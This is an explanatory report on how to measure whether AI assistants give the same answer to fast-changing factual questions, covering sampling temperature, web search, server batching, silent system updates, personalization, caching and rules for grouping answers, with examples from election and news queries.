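# Measuring the stability of AI assistants' answers to fast-changing factual questions

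## What answer stability means

Answer stability is the degree to which an AI assistant gives the same answer when people ask it the same question at nearly the same time. Suppose two neighbours in Ohio ask an assistant, ten minutes apart, when the 2026 general election is. The assistant tells one of them November 3, which is correct, and tells the other November 4. The election date did not change in those ten minutes, so the difference must have come from the assistant.

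The neighbours are fictional, but elements of their story have appeared in real tests of AI models. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voting questions to six AI models on behalf of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can ChatGPT Help Prospective Voters Get the Information They Need?* describes an early test in which ChatGPT's answers varied. The testers asked it three times who may vote in Illinois. Two answers included the condition that no court has declared the voter mentally incompetent, and one left it out. Two people asking the same question could therefore have come away with different ideas about whether such a ruling bars a person from voting.

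About half of US adults now use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center survey figures cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). With that many users, even a rare variation in answers reaches a lot of people.

### How an assistant produces an answer

A deployed system is the whole product a user queries, which is a language model plus hidden instructions, search tools, routing and servers. The language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The system picks one at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the correct date is November 3, and the model gives "3" a probability of 90% and "4" a probability of 10% after the word "November", about one reader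 in ten will see the wrong date under plain sampling.

Before the model starts to write, the system may search the web and add extracts from the pages it finds to the model's input. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT's own software controlled whether it searched, and it did so for most answers but not all. One person's answer may therefore rest on a page from this morning, while another's rests on what the model retained from training.

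Other layers are invisible to the user. The company places instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. Routing software assigns each request to a model version and a server, and the company may be testing a variant on some users. These layers can affect answers considerably. From about February 2, 2026, while States United was collecting data, Google AI stopped answering many election questions with written summaries, which had averaged 224.5 words, and returned only a list of links. The summaries came back on some later days, and then the links replaced them again.

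For this reason Busch-Geertsema and colleagues define stability for the whole deployed system, including retrieval, generation, routing and experiments. This is the right choice for studying what the public sees, part of which a test of the bare model can miss. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, reached five of their six models through developer interfaces, and they warn that these may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. However, testing the whole product does not show which layer caused the variation.

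### Runs, windows and answer groups

A *run* is one submission of a question to a deployed system, with no earlier conversation. Earlier messages can affect the answer because they become part of the text that the model continues. They can be hard to exclude completely. The analysts who tested Muse Spark used Meta's reset command after every question and still could not rule out some carry-over.

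Every run has to use the same wording and the same apparent location for the person asking. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, pointed out that his state is one of eight with a Harrison County. People in two of those states who type the same question about Harrison County are asking about different counties and should get different answers.

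The *collection window* is the time between the first and last of the runs being compared. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 50 runs of each question, per system and country, within minutes. Over a longer window, answers can change for other reasons. States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in September and October 2025, but in neither product's responses in January and February 2026, when it tested fewer states. Comparing an October answer with a February one would mostly measure how the products had developed.

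An *answer group* is a set of answers that assert the same thing. For example, "November 3", "Nov. 3, 2026" and "the first Tuesday after the first Monday in November" belong to the same group. Abstentions, in which the system declines to answer or says that the answer cannot be established, form their own group. A system's *leading answer* to a question is the group that its responses fall into most often.

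Testers must judge how strictly to group answers, and their choice can determine the result. In the Illinois test, a tester who compares the full lists of conditions must put the three answers into at least two groups. A tester who checks only whether each answer states the rules on citizenship, age and residence might well put all three in one group. Neither tester is wrong, but readers can learn little from a stability figure unless they know how the answers were grouped.

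*Answer stability* is the degree to which runs of one question within a collection window give the same answer while the fact has not changed. The last condition separates instability from legitimate updating. For example, Arizona's 2026 race for governor had at least nine declared candidates when States United asked about it, and filing was still open. If a tenth candidate files between two runs, a list of nine names and a list of ten can both be correct. If both runs list the same nine names, the later answer is out of date, but a tester who ignored the filing would count the match as stability. A tester therefore needs to know when each run took place and when the fact changed.

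### Questions whose answers change

How long a window can safely be depends on how long the answer lasts. The first widely known classification of this kind came from Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, who built FreshQA, a set of 600 test questions in four categories:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog for which Queen Elizabeth II was famous.
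- Slow-changing questions have answers that typically change over several years, such as the number of vehicle models that Tesla offers.
- Fast-changing questions have answers that typically change within a year or less, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize.
- False-premise questions rest on a mistake that the answer should correct. One of them asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

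A question can move between categories. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 and would become fast-changing if he married again. Vu and colleagues excluded questions from FreshQA if their answers were likely to change more than once a week, to keep the answer key manageable.

The FreshQA results are now out of date. In April 2023 the models tested had no access to the web, and GPT-4 never exceeded 15% accuracy on questions about current information. In February 2026 Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial chatbots on questions drawn from the same day's BBC News reports, and the best systems got over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. Multiple choice is easier than FreshQA's open format, but models now largely have the recent information they used to lack. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the team's summary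 for Stanford HAI, reports that the systems are still much less robust whenever the premise of a question is slightly off.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a finer scale. Its dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers are expected to change, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". It also labels each question stationary if it always belongs to the same class, or non-stationary if its class depends on circumstances. "When is the World Technology Summit held?" is stationary because the answer changes once a year. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary because the answer can change within hours during the Games but does not change between them. RecencyQA labels 1,121 of its questions non-stationary.

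RecencyQA's labels deserve some caution. Piryani and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3, classify each question 13 times and used its most frequent choice as the class. If the 13 choices fell into more than one class, they labelled the question non-stationary, even if three other models had classified it as stationary. But a spread of choices may only reflect sampling in Llama 3.3, which is what a study of answer stability tries to measure. When six graduate students labelled 240 of the questions, their majority choice matched the dataset's exact class for 76% of them and its stationarity label for 78%. RecencyQA is probably more useful for the terms it defines than for its labels on individual questions.

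Three examples show what the rate of change means for a test.

| Question | When the answer changes | A reasonable collection window |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of the United States? | Normally every few years | A day, except around a handover |
| What is the deadline to register to vote in Michigan? | With each election, or when the rules change | A day, after a check for rule changes |
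| Who is leading the Olympic medal table? | Within hours during the Games | Minutes, with a check of the results |

Here, a fast-changing question is one whose correct answer *can* change within a year, and sometimes within hours. The questions about the deadline and the medal table qualify. The question about the presidency qualifies whenever the office may change hands within the year, which can happen without warning if the president resigns.

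### Stability and accuracy

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues write that "a stable answer can be wrong". The neighbours' question about Election Day shows how stability and correctness combine. The numbers in this table are made up, and each cell describes ten runs within a few minutes.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Stable and right: all ten answers give November 3. | Stable and wrong: all ten answers give November 4. |
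| **Unstable** | Unstable and sometimes right: six answers give November 3 and four give November 4. | Unstable and always wrong: five answers give November 4, and five give November 5, the date of the 2024 election. |

Stability is a matter of degree, so the line between the rows is a simplification.

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report something close to a stable wrong answer in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They asked a small language model, Mistral-7B, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly named Nawaz Sharif. It also wrongly named him for 1970, 1995 and 2010. These were different questions, not repeated runs of one, but the same mechanism, in which a popular name comes up whatever the date, would give one user after another the same wrong answer. Asking again or comparing answers with another user would not reveal the error,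 because the name would be the same.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on when people check what chatbots tell them, gives an example of an unstable answer that is sometimes right. One question asked about investments that an investment firm made in 2025. Many web sources matched only the firm or only the year, and chatbots usually failed to answer correctly but occasionally succeeded, so whether a user learned the truth depended partly on luck.

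A single run is not enough to place an answer in the table. Tech.co's *Study*, an article on research by the BBC, reports that ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister after he had left office. Everyone who asked that day may have got the same outdated name, or only one person in twenty. It is also unclear how often Muse Spark would repeat its wrong answer about Election Day, because de la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt only once, which they list as a limitation.

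Average accuracy does not show whether a system's answers are stable. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of a set of questions correctly on average. The first gives the same answer to a question every time, and is right on nine questions in ten. The second answers each question correctly in nine runs out of ten. Two people who ask the second system the same question get different answers at least 18% of the time, since that is the chance that exactly one of them gets the correct answer (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The scores above 90% that Suzgun and colleagues found could come from either kind of system.

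### Related properties

Agreement across rewordings is separate from agreement across runs, because each run repeats the exact words. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested both by asking 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times in their original form and in five rewordings. The answers were highly consistent overall, but their consistency depended on the phrasing. Users may confuse the two kinds of agreement. A Copilot user in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) guessed that identical wording might produce identical answers, but sampling alone can make them differ.

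Stability also does not imply that different assistants agree. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity named the same three other sports every time.

Finally, holding to an answer when a user pushes back is a property of conversations. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that a long exchange could shift a model towards the user's position, but a run ends with the first answer, before the user can object.

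## Why the same question gets different answers

Two runs of the same question can give different answers because the fact, the available evidence, or the system changed between them, or by chance. An assistant's answers should follow the facts and the evidence, so differences caused by a change in either are legitimate updating, while differences caused by the system or by chance are instability.

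| What differed | Example | Is it instability? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | A governor resigned between the runs. | No. The later answer ought to differ. |
| The available evidence | Officials published more election results. | No, if each answer fits the evidence at the time. |
| The system | The company edited the system prompt. | Yes, but a tester should report it separately. |
| Only chance | The system sampled a different word. | Yes. |

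"Available evidence" means what anyone could have found at the time of the run, whether or not the system's search returned it. If a news report was online during both runs and only one run found it, the evidence was the same, so a difference between the answers is instability. New evidence does not have to be an official figure. On X, for example, a community note (a correction that users attach to a post) has changed the answers of Grok, xAI's assistant.

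Even a correction that improves an assistant counts as instability. If a company fixes an error at noon, people who ask at 11:55 and at 12:05 get different answers to a question whose correct answer has not changed, and probably nobody tells them why. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, splits the variance in answers into parts that come from sampling, the phrasing of the question, the choice of model, and changes in version over time. Repeating a question averages out only the sampling part, so system changes need to be reported separately. A change of version can look just like chance in data from a single period, so testers have to check for it.

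### Death tolls, vote counts and resignations

Suppose officials put an earthquake's death toll at 112 at 2 p.m. and 131 at 3 p.m., and an assistant answers "112" at 2:50 and "131" at 3:10. The reported toll may have risen partly because injured people died in hospital, which changed the fact, and partly because rescuers found people who had died earlier, which changed only the evidence. A tester does not need to separate the two, because nobody knows the true toll yet and the practical standard is the latest figure from a named authority. Both answers matched the latest figure when they were given.

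If one run gives 112 at 3:10 and another gives 131 at 3:12, the answer is unstable. The search may have returned an older page in one of the runs. The answer "112 as of 2 p.m." is harder to classify because at 3:10 it is out of date but still true. The tester has to decide in advance whether to group it with a bare "112".

When only some of the votes have been counted, the right answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. The answer to "Who is leading in the count?" can change with every batch of results, while voters have already decided the answer to "Who won?", even though it only becomes clear as the count proceeds. With 40% of a close race counted, the right response to "Who won?" is that there is no result yet. A system that says this in half of its runs and names the current leader as the winner in the other half is unstable, even if that candidate later wins.

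Suppose an officeholder announces a resignation at 10:05, between a run at 10:00 and a run at 10:10. If the resignation takes effect immediately, the correct answer changes between the runs, and the old name is wrong at 10:10. But resignations often take effect later than they are announced. If this one takes effect at the end of the month, the old name is still correct at 10:10 and the successor's name is wrong. The answer key has to include the time the fact changed, which may not be the time of the news report.

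Some questions have two defensible answers. There are 193 countries if one counts the members of the United Nations, and 195 if one adds its two observer states. A system that answers 193 in some runs and 195 in others is unstable, because neither the world nor the evidence changed between runs. Both answers are reasonable, but a user who sees only one does not learn that the other exists. A system that gives both numbers every time and explains why they differ would be stable and more useful.

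Finally, a system can be completely stable and still wrong. Suppose a minister left office three weeks ago, but all fifty of today's runs still name her as the minister. The runs agree, and the fact did not change during the collection window, so this is an error rather than instability.

### How long the collection window can be

A short calculation shows how long a window is safe. If a fact changes at average rate r, and the changes are independent of each other and equally likely at any moment, the chance that it does not change within a window of length w is exp(−rw). The chance of at least one change is therefore

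1 − exp(−rw).

A fact that changes once a month on average has an r of 1/43,200 per minute. In a ten-minute window, rw is about 0.00023, so the chance of a change is about 0.02%. A count that officials update once an hour on average has an r of 1/60 per minute. In the same window, rw is about 0.17 and the chance of a change is about 15%. Solving the formula for w gives −ln(1 − p)/r, the longest window for a chosen risk p. The last column of this table uses a risk of 1%.

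| Average rate of change | Chance of a change in 10 minutes | In 1 hour | In 24 hours | Longest window for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 0.02% | 0.14% | 3.3% | 7 hours |
| Once a week | 0.10% | 0.59% | 13% | 1.7 hours |
| Once a day | 0.69% | 4.1% | 63% | 14 minutes |
| Once an hour | 15% | 63% | Nearly 100% | 36 seconds |

Ten minutes is a realistic time for collecting repeated answers to a question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues took a median of 6.7 minutes to run a question 50 times on ChatGPT, and about 3 minutes each on Gemini and Perplexity. That is fast enough for facts that change daily, but a count that changes hourly would still have an 11% chance of changing during the ChatGPT runs.

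The risk also grows with the number of questions. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) asked two models 288 questions about current facts, such as who holds an office. Kale verified all the answers as of November 13, 2025, and ran the whole experiment on November 13 and 14. If such answers change once a year on average, one or two of the 288 would change within two days.

The formula is only a guide, because real changes are often not spread evenly. A death toll rises quickly at first and then slowly, so r should be the rate at the time of the test, not the average over the whole disaster. If officials publish on the hour, a tester can avoid the update by starting at five past. Testers can also plan around registration deadlines and handovers of office, which have known dates.

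Fast-moving counts can change within any practical testing window, so testers have to record when each run took place and the period during which each answer was correct. They can then check each run against the answer that was correct at the time, and compare two runs only if both fall in the same period. Suppose a tester makes 50 runs and the correct answer changes after the first 20. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of runs, 625 can still be used to measure instability, and the other 600 have to be excluded because they include one run from before the change and one from after it.

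### Sampling temperature

Several parts of a deployed system can cause instability. *QUIVER* (2026), a framework for analysing systems made of several AI components, provides a test for locating the source. If a component gives different outputs for identical inputs, the variation starts there. Otherwise the component only passes on variation from its inputs. Each of the experiments below holds some inputs fixed, which is much easier for people who run the model and the search tool themselves than for people who test a consumer app.

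The most familiar source is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Take the model that gets the election date wrong one time in ten. If 10% is the probability of the wrong date at temperature 1, it is only 1.2% at temperature 0.5 and 25% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the system always picks the token with the highest score.

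*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures how much the wording of outputs varies when a prompt is repeated. At temperature 0.7, almost every repeat produced a new text. At temperature 0, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. These figures count any difference in the text, so they are a poor measure of how often the answer itself changed.

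To isolate the effect of sampling, a tester sends the same input to the same model many times at its usual temperature and again at temperature 0, with search switched off. The extra disagreement at the usual temperature comes from sampling. This experiment is getting harder to run on commercial models. The web interfaces that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested have no temperature setting, and some developer interfaces now ignore it. According to documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), the setting has no effect from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of how models do in an economics exam, quotes a similar statement about DeepSeek's reasoning model. When that study gave the model the same problem twice with the temperature nominally at zero, both final answers were correct and identical,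 but the derivations differed.

### Rounding and server batches

A model's outputs can vary even at temperature 0, partly because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up a very large number of products for every token it writes. If the order of addition changes, the tokens' scores can change slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other one.

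In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) observed such ties. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. Where two answers to the same question diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on the first configuration. On the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead, and the answers differed from that word on.

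The effect on correctness was largest for models that write out long chains of reasoning, where an early difference can grow. One such model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, compared with less than 2 points for the two models without long reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format, the variation on these problems nearly disappeared for all four models.

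The order of addition can change from one request to the next, even on the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the many parallel threads in a graphics processor, which can finish in a different order each time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted this explanation and argued that it misses the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time, and the calculations a model performs to produce text generally do not depend on which thread finishes first.

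According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is that servers process requests from several users together in a batch. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, because the fastest split depends on the size. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users.

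The lab isolated this cause in an experiment. It asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

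These 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, but a tester who asked for Feynman's city of birth would have found the same answer in all of them, because Queens is part of New York City.

Batching probably seldom changes a factual answer when the model strongly favours one token. In tests reported in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the top token for 1.0% of prompts. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding will therefore hardly ever change the election date a model gives if the model is almost certain of it, but might change the answer when two candidates for a recently filled post have similar probabilities.

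Companies could remove this source of variation, but their systems would run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on shared servers, where the speed of a whole batch fell by 56% when one of its 11 requests required a repeatable output. These slowdowns may be why operators have mostly used such methods for debugging. More recently, *Detent* (2026) presented a way to serve models with batch-invariant results at close to normal speed, so lost speed may soon be a weaker argument against batch invariance. Batch invariance would not make a consumer assistant fully repeatable, though, since the system would still sample its words and search the web.

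### Whether the system searches, and for what

For fast-changing questions, whether a model searches probably matters more than rounding. Kale tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 288 questions whose answers had all changed since both models' training data ended, so a model that relied on its memory would be wrong. The questions included words such as "currently", and Kale checked that the right answer to each appeared in the first one or two Google results. Kale set the temperature to 0 and let the models search up to twice per question.

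| | Questions with a search | Correct answers overall | Correct answers when the model searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | About 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | About 67% |

The last column follows from the other two because accuracy was zero when the models did not search. When they did search, they still got between a fifth and a third of the questions wrong. Kale attributes this mainly to badly worded search queries. Accuracy was also lower when the models searched twice, which suggests that a second query rarely made up for a poor first one.

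Kale's data have one outcome for each question, so they don't measure how much instability the search decision causes. GPT-5-mini may skip the search on the same 12.5% of questions every time, in which case the decision causes errors but no instability. Or it may search on any given question with a probability of 87.5%. Then, if two people asked the same question, there would be about a 22% chance (2 × 0.875 × 0.125) that only one of them got a search. The truth is probably in between, and running each question repeatedly would settle it. Both models were small ones from 2025, and current models may search more reliably.

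A tester can isolate the effect of the decision to search by forcing a search in one set of runs and letting the model decide in another. If the answers disagree less when every run searches, that decision was one source of the disagreement. The tester can isolate the effect of the search query's wording by supplying the same query every time.

### Search results that change

The same query can return different search results at different times. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained models to do research on the web, repeated 100 Google queries and found noticeably different results even after a short interval, with larger differences after a week. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes the same problem with Tavily, a commercial search service whose index and ranking method are not public. Its test questions all had permanent answers. Two runs could still take different paths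 and need different numbers of searches before both reached the right answer, so unstable search results do not always lead to unstable answers.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) tried to separate chance from real change over time. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity 32 questions about consumer topics in Switzerland, once a day for about eight weeks and then up to ten times in quick succession. To measure the overlap between the sources cited in two answers, they divided the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources in both answers combined. Depending on the topic, the average overlap was 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next and 0.32 to 0.43 within 24 hours. An extra day seemed to make little difference, and they conclude that chance accounts for most of the variation.

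That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of data come from different weeks. The brands mentioned in the answers overlapped less within a day (0.33 to 0.48) than between days (0.45 to 0.59). Time alone cannot make answers more alike, so something else must have differed between the two collections.

Replaying fixed search results is the best way to find out whether search makes the answers vary. The tester saves the pages that one run retrieved and gives the model the same pages in every later run. If the answers still vary, the model is a source of variation; otherwise, the variation came from the search. Outside observers can only use a weaker test, checking whether runs with the same visible queries and sources agree more. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did this and found that visible queries and sources explained little of the disagreement.

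### Routing and silent updates

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that companies change their systems without notice. The researchers asked assistants from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and used them to support ethnonationalist conclusions that mainstream biology rejects. The researchers collected ratings in four periods between October 2025 and February 2026, using both the public websites and the developer interfaces (APIs), where they set the temperature to 0.

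In the first period, the ratings from Grok 4's website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. About two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The mean from the API was 24.8 in both periods. xAI published no explanation, but between the two periods Elon Musk reposted a message on X that cited sources inside the company about an update to Grok's system prompts.

This update made the answers much more stable but, by the standard of mainstream biology, worse on average, so a tester who measured only stability would have recorded an improvement.

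In November 2025, a newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave similar ratings through the API and the website, with means of 74.8 and 71.7. In February 2026, the API mean was 75.0, but 13 of the 15 website runs returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42. The model had the same name in both places, but outsiders cannot check whether the website used the same model with different instructions or sent requests elsewhere.

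Other companies' systems also differed between interfaces. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to give a rating in all 15 website runs but gave a rating of 25 in every API run. GPT-5.1 Chat declined in 6 of 20 API runs and gave a number in the other 14, so its responses varied even within a single window.

The study is limited as evidence about factual questions because it used one contested statement, a credibility rating is partly a judgement, and the website samples were small. But its design is good for isolating changes to a system. Scarso and colleagues sent the same input through the website and the API in each period, so when only the website's answers changed, they could attribute the change to the website's configuration.

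The study also included two control statements, one well established and one clearly refuted. Every system rated both correctly in every period, with mean ratings of 95 to 100 for the established statement and 0 to 5 for the refuted one. Testing only easy questions like these would therefore have missed the Grok update. To catch such changes, testers should include questions on which the system is almost evenly split between answers.

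Companies often let developers request a fixed version of a model through an API, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that hardly anyone outside the companies checks that the version stays the same. Some APIs return the probabilities of the tokens as well as the text. Tracking these probabilities for a fixed prompt is more sensitive than comparing answers, and the paper reports that it could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Consumer apps do not normally show these probabilities, so people testing them have to rely on the answers.

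Routing can also send two people to different models at the same moment. The visible labels do not always help identify the model. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, nearly all ChatGPT responses had the same model label, Perplexity's had none, and the few mixed labels had no consistent effect on the answers. The best experiment would request each model by name and compare its answers with the automatic router's. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to record at least the provider, model, version, date and settings of every query.

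### Time of day

If batches grow when a service is busy, answers might also change with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for such a pattern in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent the same prompt, a multiple-choice problem from the German Physics Olympiad, to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, always at temperature 1. They scored each of the 6,930 responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The mean score was 0.632, with no overall trend over the three months.

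They then averaged each group of ten scores and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles were statistically significant, with periods between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days. Together the six accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averages and could change the expected score by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest. None had a period of exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends, which should produce cycles of about 21 and 28 hours. They observed cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

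They suggest the cause may be that companies save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of the model, but they did not test this.

There are two reasons to doubt that the rhythm is real. First, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of about 0.0068 (0.26² ÷ 10) even if the system never changed. The actual variance of the averages, calculated from the published strengths of the six cycles and their 20.3% share, was about 0.0069, which leaves very little for a daily or weekly rhythm to explain. Second, the significance test allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of roughly 87 frequencies, so about four cycles would pass it in pure noise.

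Tschisgale and Wulff propose an experiment that would isolate the effect of server load by repeating the study with a model on a private computer that nobody else uses. If load causes the rhythm, the rhythm should disappear there.

They also recommend spreading measurements over at least a full week. A tester can still use short collection windows, such as ten minutes of runs at many different times of the week, compare runs only within each window, and then check whether stability or the leading answer differs between windows.

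### Location, personalization and stored answers

Two people who type the same question may send the system different inputs, because the app may add their location, earlier conversations or saved details about them. Some of the resulting differences in answers are correct. For example, residents of different Harrison Counties should get different answers to a question about their own county. Other differences are hard to justify, because a user's age, for instance, should not affect which prime minister the system names.

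Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether personal details change models' answers. They asked 19 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, 100 times per model, each time adding a description of a different fictional person that included age, sex and education. Scores for how similar the answers were in meaning ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 would mean the same answers for everyone. Answers about world leaders were the most consistent, and answers about the job market were the least.

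These scores do not show how much of the difference the personal details caused. Two answers to the same fictional person would also differ by chance, especially when the request is for any five facts. To isolate personalization, a tester needs to run the question several times for one person and, at the same time, for different people. If answers differ more between people than between repeats for one person, the excess comes from personalization. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues made this comparison for location and found that switching between Germany and the United States usually changed the answers little, though it mattered a good deal for some questions.

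A cache, by contrast, makes answers look more stable. Some systems save time and money by storing and reusing responses or copies of web pages. If an app stored whole answers, fifty runs could return the same stored answer, and their agreement would not be evidence of stability. Testers can check for this by counting word-for-word duplicates, because a long sampled answer rarely comes out exactly the same twice. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, identical texts made up at most 0.062% of the pairs compared for any of the three products, so whole-answer caching cannot have been common there.

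Stored web pages are harder to detect, because the system can word each answer differently while using the same old copy. To isolate their effect, a tester can publish a page with a number on it, change the number at a known time, and ask the assistant about it repeatedly. The delay before the new number appears in the answers shows how long the system, or its search provider, keeps old copies. If that delay were a day, every user who asked about a death toll that officials update hourly would get the same outdated figure.

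## Counting how often answers agree

To measure answer stability, a tester groups the runs of a question by answer and then calculates a score from the group sizes. The calculation is easy, but the tester needs clear rules for deciding which answers belong together.

### When two answers are the same

The simplest rule for agreement compares answers character by character, which works for little besides multiple-choice letters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, gives the example of a question whose answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model may write "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", which exact matching would count as different answers.

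Normalization removes many such differences. The tester ignores capitals and punctuation, converts dates to one format and keeps a table of alternative names. This still misses some matches. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" share no words, though they meant the same thing as answers to its question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues merged labels that differed only in capitals, then had a language model group the remaining names for the same item. Two people checked 180 of the resulting lists and found no mistakes in the first items and mistakes in 1.1% of the full lists.

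Comparing numerical answers requires a tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of a well-known OpenAI test of short factual questions, sets the tolerance by the size of the number. Counts up to 50 generally have to match exactly, numbers from 51 to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. When the right answer is 120,000, the original test's grading instructions, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), accept both 115,000 and 124,000, while the new ones accept only 118,000 to 122,000. *Grading the Grader* (2026), which evaluates a data analysis system, allows 3% for every number.

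These tolerances were designed for comparing an answer with a key, and they cause two problems when a tester compares answers with each other. First, with a 1% tolerance, 1,200 matches 1,210 and 1,210 matches 1,221, but 1,200 does not match 1,221, so the groups depend on which answer the tester starts with. Fixed bands or a fixed reference value solve this. Second, a tolerance can hide an update. If officials raise a count from 8,282 to 8,333, a 1% tolerance puts the old and new figures in the same group.

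A more general rule, mutual entailment, treats two answers as the same if each implies the other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to group answers before looking for errors. They compared each answer in turn with one member of every existing group. The answer joined a group if the two implied each other, and started a new group if it matched none. The comparison included the question, because "Paris" implies nothing alone but, as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", implies "The capital of France is Paris."

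Mutual entailment separates two answers when one is more detailed than the other. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The procedure put these answers in two groups because the year alone does not imply the full date. Farquhar and colleagues say that the difference was probably irrelevant in this case. It would matter a great deal for a voter registration deadline.

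Suppose an assistant is asked in three runs how many people a flood has displaced, and it answers "about 1,200", "1,214" and "more than a thousand". Depending on the rule for matching answers, none or all of the pairs agree.

| Rule | Answer groups | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Three | 0 of 3 |
| Numbers within 1% | Three, because 1,200 is 1.2% below 1,214 | 0 of 3 |
| Numbers within 3% | Two: "about 1,200" with "1,214", and "more than a thousand" | 1 of 3 |
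| Mutual entailment | Three, because the vaguer answers do not imply 1,214 | 0 of 3 |
| No contradiction | One | 3 of 3 |

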